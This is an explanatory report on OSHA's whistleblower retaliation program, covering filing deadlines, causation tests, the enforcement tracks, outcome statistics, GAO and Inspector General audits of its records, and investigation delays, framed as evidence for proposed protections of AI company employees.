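# The track record of OSHA's whistleblower protection program and what it predicts for AI employees

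## How a retaliation complaint moves through OSHA

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the US Department of Labor, sets and enforces workplace safety standards. It also runs the Whistleblower Protection Program, which investigates workers' complaints that an employer punished them for reporting hazards, fraud or other breaches of federal law. OSHA's *Whistleblower Statutes Summary Chart*, updated in September 2024, lists 25 statutes under which workers can bring such complaints, in fields including aviation, nuclear power, securities, food, railroads and tax. Members of Congress have proposed sending retaliation complaints by employees of AI companies to the Labor Department too, so the program's record is evidence of what those employees could expect.

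A retaliation complaint concerns the punishment, not the hazard the employee reported. OSHA's *Whistleblower Investigations Manual* (2022), the handbook for the agency's investigators, gives the example of a roofer whose employer suspends her for reporting a lack of fall protection. Safety inspectors deal with the fall protection, while a whistleblower investigator has to find out why the employer suspended her.

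### How the list grew

The first whistleblower law OSHA enforced was Section 11(c) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, which forbids anyone to fire or otherwise discriminate against a worker for making a complaint related to that act. During the 1970s Congress wrote similar clauses into statutes on water pollution, drinking water, toxic substances, clean air and nuclear energy, but OSHA did not handle all of them at first. *Whistleblower Protection Program* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, traces the history. OSHA began taking complaints from truckers in 1983. The Labor Department's Wage and Hour Division handled complaints under the nuclear statute until 1997, when the department moved them to OSHA. Congress then added laws covering aviation in 2000, corporate fraud and pipelines in 2002, public transit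 in 2007 and consumer products in 2008.

By January 2009, OSHA enforced the whistleblower provisions of 17 statutes. Congress has since added eight more, covering health insurance, consumer finance, food safety, motor vehicle defects, seamen, tax, antitrust and money laundering. Except for the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, other agencies administer the laws that these workers say were violated. For example, the Federal Aviation Administration regulates airlines and the Securities and Exchange Commission regulates public companies. OSHA sends each agency copies of the complaints and findings in its field, and the agency can pursue the underlying violation.

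Retaliation complaints raise much the same question in an airline, a bank or a nuclear plant, which makes it less odd that OSHA investigates them. To decide whether an airline fired a mechanic because of something she reported, an investigator looks at motive, personnel records and the treatment of her coworkers. The investigator generally doesn't have to decide whether the airline broke a rule. A reasonable, good-faith belief that it did is usually enough, and OSHA tells workers that the law generally protects them even if they turn out to be mistaken. Truckers who refuse to drive on the ground that driving would violate a safety regulation are an exception, because they have to be right. Still, investigators at a workplace safety agency must judge what it was reasonable to believe about reactor maintenance or revenue accounting.

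### Filing and intake

The deadline for complaining to OSHA depends on which statute covers the report. If an airline fires an aircraft mechanic after she reports a skipped inspection, the aviation statute, known as AIR21, gives her 90 days. If she had reported a missing guardrail in the hangar instead, section 11(c) would have given her 30. Six environmental statutes also allow 30 days, and a statute on shipping containers allows 60. Fourteen of the 25 statutes allow 180 days, including the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX), which protects people who report corporate fraud, and the Energy Reorganization Act (ERA), which protects nuclear workers.

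The 30-day filing period starts the day after the employer has both made the decision and told the worker about it. She can complain orally or in writing, in any language, and she doesn't have to name the right statute, because OSHA is responsible for identifying it. OSHA extends the deadline if a debilitating illness kept her from filing, the employer hid the punishment from her, or she filed on time with another agency that has no power to grant her a remedy. Under the OSHA manual, the agency does not extend the deadline because she didn't know about it or spent the 30 days on a union grievance, and settlement talks with the employer are not enough by themselves to extend it.

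The next step is intake. Under the 2022 manual, an investigator had to contact every complainant before closing a complaint. A federal directive of March 9, 2026, reproduced in the Alaska Department of Labor and Workforce Development's *Whistleblower Complaint Intake Closure Procedures* (2026), allows OSHA to close some complaints based on the written complaint alone. These are complaints that plainly fall outside every OSHA statute, were filed late with no sign of an excuse, or describe a safety problem but no retaliation. The worker gets a letter and has 15 days to respond. After that, she cannot request a review of the closure and would have to file again, which is little help if the 30-day filing deadline has passed.

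The remaining complaints go to a screening interview. The investigator checks that the worker filed in time, that the statute covers both her and the employer, and that she has alleged each element of retaliation. If so, OSHA dockets the complaint, meaning it opens a case. If not, the investigator asks her to agree to close the complaint. If she agrees, the complaint is screened out, the employer never hears of it, and she gives up any review. If she refuses, she can have OSHA docket the complaint and dismiss it at once. This preserves her right to object, but the employer learns that she complained. Some dismissals in OSHA's records therefore involved no investigation.

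### The four elements and the tests of causation

The mechanic has to allege four things to get past intake, and OSHA has to find evidence of all four to decide in her favor.

1. She engaged in protected activity, such as reporting a suspected violation to her manager or to a regulator.
2. The employer knew or suspected that she had done so. Investigators can infer this: if someone complains to OSHA about the only lathe in a plant, the employer can work out that it was probably the lathe operator.
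3. The employer took an adverse action, meaning anything that could dissuade a reasonable employee from reporting. Dismissal qualifies, but so can a demotion, a threat or a bad word to other employers.
4. The protected activity caused the adverse action.

The statutes differ most on the fourth. Section 11(c) and two smaller statutes, on asbestos in schools and on shipping containers, use a "but for" test, under which the worker must show that the employer would not have acted without her report. The report need not have been the only reason, or even the main one. Sixteen statutes, including SOX, AIR21, ERA and every statute that has joined the list since 2000, use a "contributing factor" test, under which the report need only have affected the decision in some way, even if other reasons did too. The employer can then escape liability only with clear and convincing evidence that it would have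 done the same thing anyway. The six environmental statutes use a test between these two. The report must have been a substantial ("motivating") factor, and the employer escapes liability if it would more likely than not have acted anyway.

Suppose the mechanic also had a poor attendance record, her managers brought up her report when they discussed firing her, and the airline would probably have fired her for attendance alone. She would lose under the "but for" test but win under the "contributing factor" test, which requires the airline to show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway. "Probably" falls short of that standard. The choice of test mainly determines which side loses when the employer's motives are uncertain, and some uncertainty remains unless the employer confesses.

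At this stage OSHA asks whether there is reasonable cause to believe that retaliation occurred. According to the OSHA manual, this is a somewhat lower standard than the one at a hearing, where the evidence must show that retaliation is more likely than not.

### The investigation

Once OSHA has docketed the complaint, it notifies the employer and asks for a position statement, a written defense due within 20 days. An investigator, who represents neither side, interviews the worker, then the managers and any coworkers with relevant information. The employer's lawyer can generally attend interviews with managers but not those with other employees, which are private. The worker can then rebut the employer's account.

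Much of the investigator's work is testing the employer's explanation. If the airline blames attendance, the investigator should find out whether the mechanic missed the shifts, whether the airline followed its own disciplinary steps, and how it treated other employees with similar records. An explanation that keeps changing counts against the employer, as does a dismissal soon after the report.

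The investigator's powers depend on the statute. The manual provides for subpoenas, which compel people to hand over documents or answer questions, only under section 11(c), the asbestos statute and the Affordable Care Act. If an employer refuses to cooperate in an aviation, nuclear or securities case, the investigator can warn that OSHA may decide the case without the employer's input or infer that the withheld evidence would hurt the employer. This warning puts real pressure on an employer with a weak case, but it is less likely to produce an email that only the employer has and the investigator doesn't know exists.

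At the end, the investigator writes a report of investigation, an internal memo that sets out the chronology, analyzes each element and the employer's defense, and recommends an outcome. A supervisor reviews the file and signs the report or returns it for more work. The investigator also holds a closing conference with the party about to lose, who can offer new evidence. OSHA then sends both sides a determination letter, formally titled "Secretary's Findings". OSHA's *What to Expect During a Whistleblower Investigation* explains that the parties can settle at any point before the letter, either with the agency's help or through their own agreement, which OSHA has to approve.

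OSHA has 30 days to investigate complaints under the environmental and nuclear statutes and 60 days under the other statutes that lead to an administrative judge. GAO lists the deadline for section 11(c) as 90 days. Investigations often run well past these limits, but a missed deadline does not end the case. The worker may ask OSHA to stop investigating and issue findings on the evidence it has, so that she can move on to a judge, except under section 11(c) and the two smaller statutes that work like it.

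### Two tracks after the finding

What OSHA can do after finding retaliation depends on the statute. Under section 11(c) and the asbestos and container statutes, it cannot order an employer to do anything. If OSHA believes retaliation occurred, it refers the case to the Solicitor of Labor, the Labor Department's legal office. The Solicitor's office sues the employer in federal district court if it agrees to take the case and the Department of Justice gives permission. The worker cannot bring that suit herself. If either the Solicitor's office or the Department of Justice judges the case unsuitable for litigation, OSHA generally dismisses it, even if its own investigator thought the employer had broken the law. After a dismissal, the worker has 15 days to ask OSHA's national office to review the file, but she has no right to a hearing. The Labor Department can also settle with the employer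 without her consent.

Under the other 22 statutes, OSHA issues its findings as an order, and either side can object, normally within 30 days, and ask for a hearing before a Labor Department administrative law judge (ALJ). The judge hears the case afresh and need not defer to OSHA's findings. The losing side can petition the Administrative Review Board (ARB), which decides such appeals for the Secretary of Labor, and then, under most of the statutes, a federal court of appeals. The worker may have to argue the case without the government's help, because the department normally takes no part after OSHA issues its findings, except in trucking and shipping cases.

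The second track offers some fired workers preliminary reinstatement, which returns them to work before any hearing. Under 15 of the 22 statutes, including SOX and AIR21 but not ERA, if OSHA finds reasonable cause, it generally must order the employer to take the worker back immediately. The employer first gets a summary of the evidence and 10 days to answer it. HSE Review, in *Inspection company ordered to reinstate whistleblower* (2026), reported a reinstatement order in April 2026 for a worker who had raised safety concerns about the construction of a gas pipeline in Oklahoma. Under section 11(c), only a court can order reinstatement.

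The other feature, the kick-out, lets a worker under 15 statutes (not quite the same 15) take her claim to federal district court if the Secretary of Labor has not issued a final decision within a set period and she did not cause the delay in bad faith. The period is 180 days for SOX and three other financial statutes, 210 days for ten more and 365 days for ERA. AIR21 has no kick-out, so the mechanic would have to stay with the Labor Department however long it took. An OSHA decision is not final if a party has objected to it, so a worker can use the kick-out long after the investigation ends. In one trucking case in the U.S. Department of Labor's *Administrative Review Board Decisions*, a worker complained in November 2024 and OSHA dismissed the complaint in September 2025. He asked for a hearing, and in April 2026 he told the judge that he was seeking to move the case to a federal court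 in Illinois.

The table compares four of the statutes, using OSHA's chart for everything except the 90-day figure, which comes from GAO.

| | Section 11(c) | SOX | AIR21 | ERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Workplace safety | Corporate fraud | Aviation safety | Nuclear safety |
| Filing deadline | 30 days | 180 days | 90 days | 180 days |
| Investigation deadline | 90 days | 60 days | 60 days | 30 days |
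| Kick-out | None | After 180 days | None | After 365 days |
| Reinstatement, back pay, compensatory damages | Yes, through a court | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Preliminary reinstatement | Only from a court | By OSHA order | By OSHA order | No |
| Punitive damages | Yes | No | No | No |

Section 11(c) is the only one of the four that offers punitive damages, which are awarded beyond the worker's losses to punish the employer. It also has the shortest filing deadline and the hardest causation test, and the worker cannot pursue the claim without the government's lawyers.

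### How OSHA records the result

OSHA enters one of six determinations for each docketed complaint. A merit finding means OSHA found reasonable cause to believe retaliation occurred. Under section 11(c), the government's lawsuit serves as the finding, so a complaint counts as a merit finding only if the government's lawyers agree to sue. "Settled" means the parties signed an agreement through OSHA. "Settled other" means the worker and the employer reached their own agreement and OSHA approved it. OSHA groups these three as positive outcomes.

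The remaining determinations are dismissed, withdrawn and kick-out. A withdrawal means the worker chose to drop the complaint. A kick-out means only that the claim has moved to federal court, where she may win or lose. Dismissal is the broadest of the three. OSHA dismisses a complaint when a full investigation finds no retaliation, but also when the worker stops answering its calls, when she filed too late and would not agree to close the complaint at intake, or when she asks for early findings and the evidence so far does not support her.

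The word "merit" can mislead because not everyone uses it in OSHA's narrow sense. GAO's 2009 report counts settlements as merit outcomes, and nearly all the favorable outcomes it covers were settlements, in which OSHA had not decided whether the employer retaliated.

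## Outcomes in the agency's own case statistics

Between fiscal years 2018 and 2023 (October 2017 to September 2023), OSHA recorded 19,003 determinations on docketed complaints, of which 203, or 1.1 percent, were merit findings. Another 4,570, or 24 percent, were one of the two kinds of settlement, which brings positive outcomes to 25 percent. OSHA dismissed 57 percent, workers withdrew 16 percent, and the remaining 1.7 percent were kick-outs to federal court. These figures are sums of the annual tables on OSHA's whistleblower website. Some cases apparently carry more than one determination, since OSHA completed 18,717 cases in that period, but the difference is too small to change the percentages much.

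The share of positive outcomes stayed between 24 and 27 percent in each of the six years. Safety News Alert's *More companies in violation of whistleblower laws* gives OSHA figures for 2005 to 2014 of 58 percent dismissed and 16 percent withdrawn, almost the same as in the later period.

The program-wide rate held steady partly because changes offset each other. Section 11(c) complaints grew from 59 percent of determinations in fiscal 2018 to 74 percent in fiscal 2023, while their positive share fell from 29 to 26 percent. The combined positive share for the other statutes rose unevenly from 19 to 21 percent. The program-wide rate therefore mostly, and increasingly, reflects workplace safety complaints. It excludes states that run their own safety programs, which completed 1,279 retaliation investigations in fiscal 2025.

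OSHA does not appear to have published outcomes for fiscal 2024 or 2025. In May 2026 its data page still gave fiscal 2023 as the latest year, and its entry in the federal data catalog, which OSHA modified in March 2026, still pointed to the 2023 tables. OSHA's budget request for fiscal 2027 reports that the agency docketed 3,352 complaints in fiscal 2025 and completed 3,245 investigations, but it doesn't break those investigations down by outcome. OSHA cites the Privacy Act as a reason for releasing only totals by statute, so outsiders can't look up individual cases to check how the agency coded them.

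### Differences between statutes

The six statutes in this table account for 93 percent of the determinations from fiscal 2018 to 2023. The percentages are shares of each statute's determinations, calculated from OSHA's annual tables.

| | Determinations | Merit finding | Settled | Settled other | All positive | Dismissed | Withdrawn | Kick-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 11(c) | 12,957 | 0.8% | 14.4% | 12.2% | 27.4% | 53.8% | 18.9% | Not available |
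| SOX (corporate fraud) | 803 | 1.1% | 4.0% | 15.4% | 20.5% | 58.0% | 10.3% | 11.1% |
| AIR21 (aviation) | 484 | 2.7% | 5.8% | 11.0% | 19.4% | 68.2% | 12.4% | Not available |
| ERA (nuclear) | 159 | 1.3% | 2.5% | 24.5% | 28.3% | 57.2% | 10.7% | 3.8% |
| Railroad | 1,318 | 1.5% | 2.6% | 10.2% | 14.3% | 67.9% | 8.6% | 9.3% |
| Trucking | 1,946 | 1.4% | 12.9% | 9.5% | 23.8% | 63.0% | 10.3% | 2.9% |
| All 25 statutes | 19,003 | 1.1% | 12.2% | 11.9% | 25.1% | 56.9% | 16.3% | 1.7% |

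Railroad workers had the lowest share of positive outcomes, at 14 percent, and nuclear workers had the highest, at 28 percent. The nuclear figure is based on only 159 determinations over six years, and eight fewer settlements would have put it below the trucking figure.

Section 11(c) has the causation test that is hardest for workers, yet its positive share is well above those of SOX, AIR21 and the railroad statute, which use the easier "contributing factor" test. One likely reason is that section 11(c) claims settle for much less money, so employers have less reason to fight them. The workers, employers and lawyers also differ from one statute to the next, so the table can't show what would happen if the same worker brought the same complaint under another law.

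Kick-outs make the SOX figure especially uncertain. Eighty-nine SOX complainants, about one in nine, left for federal court, and OSHA does not record what happened to them there. The share of SOX complainants who obtained something would be 21 percent if none of them won or settled in court, and 32 percent if all of them did. OSHA also publishes no reasons for withdrawals, so it counts a worker who gave up the same as one who found a better job and lost interest.

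New statutes produce very little data in their first years. OSHA began recording complaints under the antitrust and money laundering laws in fiscal 2021, shortly after Congress added them. By the end of fiscal 2023, it had made 33 determinations under the two laws, of which five were positive and none were merit findings. The tax statute first appears in the tables for fiscal 2019 and had 110 determinations by the same date. Twenty were positive, including four merit findings. The 18 percent positive rate is slightly below the average for statutes other than section 11(c), but three or four more or fewer settlements would change it noticeably.

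### Why the merit rate is not a win rate

Settlement removes strong cases before OSHA makes a finding, so the 1.1 percent figure does not mean that 99 out of 100 complainants lose. The agency encourages settlement. GAO noted in 2009 that OSHA's policy was to seek a settlement in every complaint it judged to have merit before referring the case for litigation.

Suppose OSHA dockets 100 complaints, and the evidence in 20 of them strongly favors the worker. If 19 of those 20 employers settle, OSHA records a merit rate of 1 percent, although a fifth of the workers had strong cases. The one merit finding comes from a case in which the employer refused to pay or the worker refused the employer's offer. National Law Review's *OSHA sets record whistleblower investigations*, which covers the fiscal 2014 figures, similarly describes a merit decision as what follows when the parties cannot agree.

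The merit rate can also fall while complainants do about as well as before. OSHA made 64 merit findings in fiscal 2014, or 2 percent of its determinations, and 23 in fiscal 2023, or 0.6 percent. Yet positive outcomes made up about a quarter of determinations in both years. The mix of merit findings and settlements changed much more than their total, so tracking merit findings alone would make the program seem less than a third as favorable to workers as it had been.

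OSHA counts a merit finding under section 11(c) only when the government's lawyers agree to sue, so the 105 merit findings in six years reflect those lawyers' willingness to litigate as well as the investigators' view of the evidence.

The 25 percent positive rate better shows how often complainants obtain something, but it isn't a win rate either. A settlement does not establish that the employer retaliated, since employers sometimes settle cases they expect to win because defending them would cost more. OSHA also records a settlement as positive even when the worker gets far less than she lost.

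Across the whole program, there were 2,315 agreements through OSHA ("settled") and 2,255 private agreements ("settled other"). Agreements through OSHA were more common in section 11(c) and trucking cases. In SOX and railroad cases, about four in five settlements were private, and in nuclear cases 39 out of 43 were. This fits GAO's finding that lawyers and settlement negotiations were especially common in SOX cases. For workers in SOX, railroad and nuclear cases, a positive outcome at OSHA has usually meant settling with the employer while the complaint was open, with the agency checking the terms afterward.

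The complaint may still have mattered in those private deals. An employer has more reason to negotiate when it faces an investigation and, under SOX, a possible order to reinstate the worker immediately. But some of these employers would presumably have settled anyway under the threat of a lawsuit, and OSHA's statistics can't be used to identify them.

Comparisons of the split over long periods are also unreliable. Safety News Alert, reporting on fiscal 2014, said OSHA defined "other" settlements as those reached after a case was referred to another authority. The agency's current handbook describes the category differently. In fiscal 2007, OSHA was directly involved in about seven of every ten settlements, according to officials who spoke to GAO. The later figure of about five in ten could mean that private deals have become more common, or that the agency now sorts settlements differently.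 The combined total for both kinds doesn't depend on how OSHA sorts them.

### GAO's check of the fiscal 2007 records

These rates depend on OSHA having coded its cases correctly. For its January 2009 report, GAO checked the coding by comparing entries in OSHA's database with supporting documents.

The audit ran from October 2007 to January 2009 and covered how long complaints took, how they ended, and what hindered the program. GAO obtained case data from OSHA, the Labor Department's administrative law judges and the ARB, and focused on cases closed in fiscal 2007, the most recent complete year. Its staff visited five of OSHA's ten regional offices (New York, Philadelphia, Atlanta, Denver and Seattle) and interviewed officials in the other five by phone. They also surveyed all 70 of OSHA's whistleblower investigators, 60 of whom replied.

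GAO chose the five regions to get a mix of large and small caseloads, different parts of the country, and states with and without their own safety programs. Because it did not choose them at random, the results may not hold for other regions. GAO's report shows how accurately OSHA recorded outcomes, but GAO did not try to judge whether OSHA's investigations were good or its decisions correct.

The auditors checked a sample of files for dismissed and withdrawn complaints and concluded that OSHA had recorded these outcomes accurately. They found that the settlement entries were unreliable, so they requested the documents for every settlement from that year and reviewed them by hand.

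OSHA's database contained 1,864 complaints that the agency had investigated and closed in fiscal 2007. It listed 1,221 as dismissed, 253 as withdrawn and 390 as having merit, a label that then included settlements. By that count, 21 percent of the outcomes favored the whistleblower. OSHA had recorded 371 of the 390 as settled, so only 19 had merit and no settlement.

OSHA could not produce an agreement signed by both sides for 58 of the 371 recorded settlements. GAO worked out from the internal summaries, decision letters and other papers OSHA sent instead that OSHA had dismissed five of the complaints and workers had withdrawn 18. GAO could not establish what had happened in 25 more. Most of the errors came from a single region. The favorable rate fell to 19 percent after GAO corrected the categories of the 23 dismissed or withdrawn complaints and of 12 others that OSHA had listed as having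 merit but that ended in dismissal.

Even 19 percent may be slightly too high. GAO's corrected total of 355 favorable outcomes consists of 323 confirmed settlements, seven merit findings that OSHA had issued as orders, and the 25 complaints whose outcome GAO could not determine. Without those 25, the rate is just under 18 percent. These corrections are small compared with the number of complaints that brought the worker nothing, but they suggest that a difference of two or three percentage points between years or statutes may partly reflect how outcomes were recorded.

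OSHA had concluded that the 12 dismissed complaints had merit, had not obtained settlements, and had sent them to the Solicitor of Labor for litigation, which is the route for section 11(c) complaints. According to an OSHA official, the government litigated none of them, and all 12 ended in dismissal. These cases show that a worker could get nothing even when OSHA's investigators thought the complaint had merit. Twelve complaints from one year are too few to show how often this happens, and the 105 merit findings under section 11(c) from fiscal 2018 to 2023 show that the government's lawyers have since agreed to sue in some cases.

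GAO's corrected rates of favorable outcomes for fiscal 2007 ranged from 12 percent for nuclear complaints, of which there were only 26, to 22 percent for trucking complaints. This range excludes the asbestos and pipeline laws, which together had three complaints and no favorable outcomes. The rate was 17 percent for SOX and 19 percent for both section 11(c) and AIR21. In the later period, the rates were higher, at 21 percent for SOX and 27 percent for section 11(c). Whether that is progress depends on which complaints OSHA counted.

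### How the denominator changes the rate

A positive rate of 25 percent means that 25 percent of docketed complaints had a positive outcome. Workers file many more complaints than OSHA dockets, and the annual tables don't include those closed at intake. Counting them would make the rate much lower.

In fiscal 2007, nobody knew how many complaints the program as a whole had screened out without investigating. OSHA officials told GAO that their database could not record a complaint the agency never opened, and investigators did not have to report one. Some regional offices had started keeping their own lists, and GAO collected these from the five regions it visited. Together those regions had screened out about 590 complaints and had investigated and closed 861. The most common reason for screening out a complaint was that the worker had not alleged all the elements of retaliation. Other workers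 had filed too late or with the wrong agency, or had stopped cooperating.

The regions, which GAO labeled A to E instead of naming, differed greatly. The first three columns of figures in the next table come from GAO's counts. GAO did not publish favorable rates for individual regions, so the last column is an illustration that assumes each region reached the corrected national rate of 19 percent among the complaints it investigated.

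| | Investigated and closed | Screened out | Share screened out | Favorable share of all complaints, if 19% of investigated complaints ended favorably |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region A | 163 | 222 | 58% | 8% |
| Region B | 190 | 11 | 5% | 18% |
| Region C | 364 | 281 | 44% | 11% |
| Region D | 71 | 74 | 51% | 9% |
| Region E | 73 | 2 | 3% | 18% |
| All five | 861 | 590 | 41% | 11% |

If 19 percent of investigated complaints ended favorably in both regions, Region A's 163 investigations would have produced 31 favorable outcomes, or 8 percent of all 385 complaints it handled. Region E screened out only two complaints all year, so its rate would remain close to 19 percent. The two regions would report the same success rate to headquarters, but a person who filed a complaint in Region E would have been more than twice as likely to get a favorable outcome.

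The assumption may well be wrong. If workers in Region E instead did no better than those in Region A, 8 percent of everyone who filed would have gotten a favorable outcome. Region E would then have six favorable outcomes among 73 investigated complaints, and would report a rate of 8 percent against Region A's 19. It would look like a much worse office only because it opened nearly every complaint and dismissed the hopeless ones later. The rate per docketed complaint therefore depends partly on how strict intake is, regardless of how good the investigations are.

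The regions may have differed in strictness rather than in the complaints they received. Officials told GAO that offices used different standards to screen out complaints, and that nobody held them to a common one. A complaint that was investigated in one region might have been closed at intake in another.

Intake rules also made the statutes hard to compare in 2007. OSHA could screen out complaints only under section 11(c) and the asbestos and container laws. It had to docket a late or incomplete SOX complaint and then dismiss it, unless the worker withdrew. The SOX rate of 17 percent therefore included many complaints of the kind that the section 11(c) rate of 19 percent excluded. Among comparable complaints, the SOX rate may have been higher. OSHA now also closes complaints at intake under its other statutes, which could explain some of the later rise in the SOX rate even if workers' chances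 didn't improve.

### How OSHA counts screened-out complaints now

GAO recommended that OSHA record the complaints it screens out, and OSHA did so fairly quickly. GAO's follow-up records show that in October 2010 OSHA added a database field for these complaints and the reasons for closing them, and trained staff to use it. Managers have had this information for about 16 years. The public tables still count only docketed complaints, so the total number of filings has to come from other documents.

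OSHA's *Regulations Containing Procedures for the Handling of Retaliation Complaints* (2024), a request for White House budget office approval of changes to the online complaint form, reports that OSHA received about 15,758 complaints in fiscal 2023, 73 percent of them online. OSHA docketed 3,243 complaints that year, or about one for every five it received, and closed 1,909 because they were outside its jurisdiction. Some of the remaining complaints would still have been at intake when the year ended, so they were not necessarily all screened out.

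The 891 positive outcomes of fiscal 2023 equal 5.7 percent of those 15,758 complaints, compared with 24 percent of that year's determinations. The 23 merit findings equal about 0.15 percent of complaints, or one in 685. These rates are approximate because many of the cases OSHA closed in 2023 began in earlier years, but they give the right order of magnitude as long as the number of filings did not change sharply from year to year. Leaving out the 1,909 complaints outside OSHA's jurisdiction raises the positive rate only to 6.4 percent.

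OSHA received 14,125 complaints in fiscal 2025, according to the budget request. If a quarter of the 3,245 investigations completed that year ended positively, as in the earlier period, the rate per complaint received would again be about 6 percent. OSHA has not yet published its determinations for that year, so the actual rate is unknown.

This 6 percent isn't comparable to the 11 percent estimated for the five regions in 2007, so the difference doesn't show that the odds have halved. In 2007 the regions kept their own lists of screened-out complaints, by their own standards, and under most statutes no complaints were screened out because OSHA had to docket them all. Today anyone can submit a complaint through the website at any hour, and the total includes grievances that no whistleblower law covers.

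For this reason, the rate per complaint received understates the chances of a well-prepared complainant. Someone who files on time, works for an employer that the statute covers and can describe all four elements of retaliation is likely to get past intake, so the outcomes of docketed complaints are more relevant to them. The lower rate is more relevant to a worker who isn't sure that any statute covers her report, or who files close to a 30-day deadline without advice. It also better measures how much the program achieves for everyone who turns to it.

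The number of complaints OSHA receives can change for reasons unrelated to retaliation. In February 2023, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, OSHA expanded a faster intake process nationwide after piloting it in its New York region in 2020. That change affects how many complaints reach the docket, but the revised online form affects how many OSHA receives. The form first asks about the subject of the complaint, and it sends people whose problem is only, for example, unpaid overtime or racial discrimination to the agency that handles it. OSHA doesn't count these people because they never file with it.

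OSHA credits the form with a decline in complaints and expects about 13,700 in fiscal 2026. The number of docketed complaints has stayed about level, which OSHA takes as a sign that the form diverts only complaints outside the agency's jurisdiction. That is plausible, but the number could also have stayed level if the form diverted some valid complaints and others took their place. Between fiscal 2023 and 2025, docketed complaints rose from 21 to 24 percent of those received. At least part of that increase is probably due to the form redirecting people before OSHA could count their complaints as received.

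## How long investigations and appeals take

OSHA has 30, 60 or 90 days to investigate a retaliation complaint, depending on the statute. In early 2020 the average investigation took about nine months, and a worker whose case goes through every appeal inside the Labor Department can expect to wait close to three years. The nine-month and three-year figures are approximate, partly because the department long kept poor records of when its cases began and ended.

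### Unreliable dates

For its 2009 report, GAO compared dates in OSHA's database with documents in randomly selected case files to measure processing times. It found many errors in four of the five regions it visited. In three regions, the file contradicted or did not support the recorded opening date in at least a sixth of cases. In one region, none of the closing dates matched the files. OSHA's guidance was to use the date the agency sent its determination letter, but this region used the earlier date when the supervisor signed the investigator's report.

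Some cases looked shorter in the database than they were because staff had entered an opening date up to 50 days late or a closing date up to 27 days early. Others looked longer because staff had entered a closing date up to 121 days late. That error is longer than the 90-day limit, so the database could show a case as overdue when OSHA had finished it on time. OSHA did not require anyone to check the entries, and GAO concluded that it could not report an average time for investigations.

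The records of the Administrative Review Board (ARB), which hears the last appeal inside the Labor Department, were worse. In 84 percent of the cases the board closed in fiscal 2007, the closing date in its database did not match the date on the decision letter. The board had no written guidance on recording dates and no one in charge of the data. The administrative law judges kept reliable dates.

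### What the case files showed

GAO therefore worked out some durations by hand. It pulled 30 files from three regions and could establish the length of 20 investigations.

| | Legal limit | Cases | Shortest | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 11(c) | 90 days | 6 | 41 days | 182 days |
| SOX | 60 days | 7 | 89 days | 320 days |
| Environmental statutes | 30 days | 7 | 40 days | 323 days |

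None of the 14 SOX and environmental investigations met its time limit, not even the short ones. The auditors deliberately picked cases of short, medium and long duration, so the table can't be used to estimate an average.

For nine of the cases, the auditors could also time each phase. Opening a case, which includes screening the complaint and notifying both sides, took 2 to 41 days. Gathering and analyzing the evidence took 8 to 233 days, and closing the case took up to 49 days. At their longest, the opening and closing phases each exceeded a 30-day limit.

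The 30-day limit on investigating nuclear and environmental complaints leaves little time even when everyone is prompt. Suppose a nuclear plant worker complains on June 1 and OSHA notifies the employer a week later. The employer then has 20 days, until June 28, to send its written defense. If it uses all 20, the investigator has three days before OSHA's July 1 deadline to interview managers and coworkers, hear the worker's rebuttal, write the report and get a supervisor to review it.

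The limits are also poorly matched to the work each case requires. Section 11(c) complaints have the longest limit, while SOX, aviation, nuclear and environmental complaints have 30 or 60 days, even though they tend to involve more complicated evidence and more witnesses. Officials told GAO that one SOX case took as much work as two to six section 11(c) cases. Investigators had to learn financial terminology, and the employers were often large corporations with several lawyers. In GAO's survey, 85 percent of investigators said the complexity of the data hindered them at least moderately in meeting the limits, and 73 percent said the same of the employer's lawyers. Most also blamed the size of their caseloads. Officials added that the different limits forced investigators to put 30-day cases ahead of cases that had arrived earlier.

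### Average times since 2010

GAO had already reported late investigations in 1988, as had the Department of Labor's inspector general in 2001. *OSHA Needs to Continue to Strengthen Its Whistleblower Protection Programs* (2015), a report by the department's Office of Inspector General (OIG), gives a much larger count. It covers 4,475 investigations of complaints that OSHA received between October 2012 and March 2014. OSHA missed the legal limit in 72 percent of them. The OIG, which is the department's internal auditor, tested OSHA's data and judged them reliable enough for its purposes.

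In this table, the last column adds the legal limit to the average overrun.

| Legal limit | Investigations | Past the limit | Share past the limit | Average overrun | Average length of late cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 174 | 153 | 88% | 212 days | 242 days |
| 60 days | 1,747 | 1,345 | 77% | 180 days | 240 days |
| 90 days | 2,554 | 1,708 | 67% | 146 days | 236 days |
| All | 4,475 | 3,206 | 72% | 163 days | 238 days |

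Late investigations lasted about 240 days on average whichever time limit applied, so a shorter limit did not get workers faster decisions. Shorter limits may even have been associated with slower decisions. If we include investigations that finished on time, cases with a 30-day limit averaged at least 213 days, and those with a 90-day limit averaged no more than 188.

OIG presented 238 days as the average for the investigations in its audit, but the arithmetic in the table suggests that the figure covers only the late ones. Including the cases that were not late would bring the average down to between 170 and 193 days. However, 1,116 of the late cases were still open when OSHA supplied its data in July 2014, so they ultimately took longer than the time counted in these averages.

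*COVID-19* (2020), an audit by the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General of how OSHA handled whistleblower complaints during the pandemic, cites an average of 279 days to close an investigation, from an OSHA performance report for the quarter ending in March 2020. The auditors compared this with the earlier 238 days and with 150 days from a 2010 audit, and described a steady increase. If the 238-day average excludes cases closed on time, the increase after 2014 was probably larger than the 41 days they calculated. The size of the earlier increase is also uncertain, because the 150-day average may or may not exclude those cases.

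Complaints that fail at intake end much sooner. Between February and May 2020, OSHA closed 2,220 complaints without docketing them, after an average of 10 days. It docketed another 1,133 and had finished investigating 252 of them by the end of May, in an average of 42 days. The other 881 were still open. The 42-day average covers only cases quick enough to begin and end within those four months, so it is not a reliable estimate for a typical investigation.

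Regions also differ widely from the national averages. The worst figures come from the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *Region IX Whistleblower Protection Program Complaints Were Not Complete or Timely* (2020), an audit of OSHA's San Francisco-based region. The auditors sampled complaints from October 2010 to September 2018 and found that 88 percent of investigations had exceeded their time limits, by an average of 634 days. Whistleblowers Blog's *OIG Clears OSHA Office of Misconduct but Documents Major Problems* gives the count as 66 out of 75. Including the time allowed, the late investigations took around two years on average.

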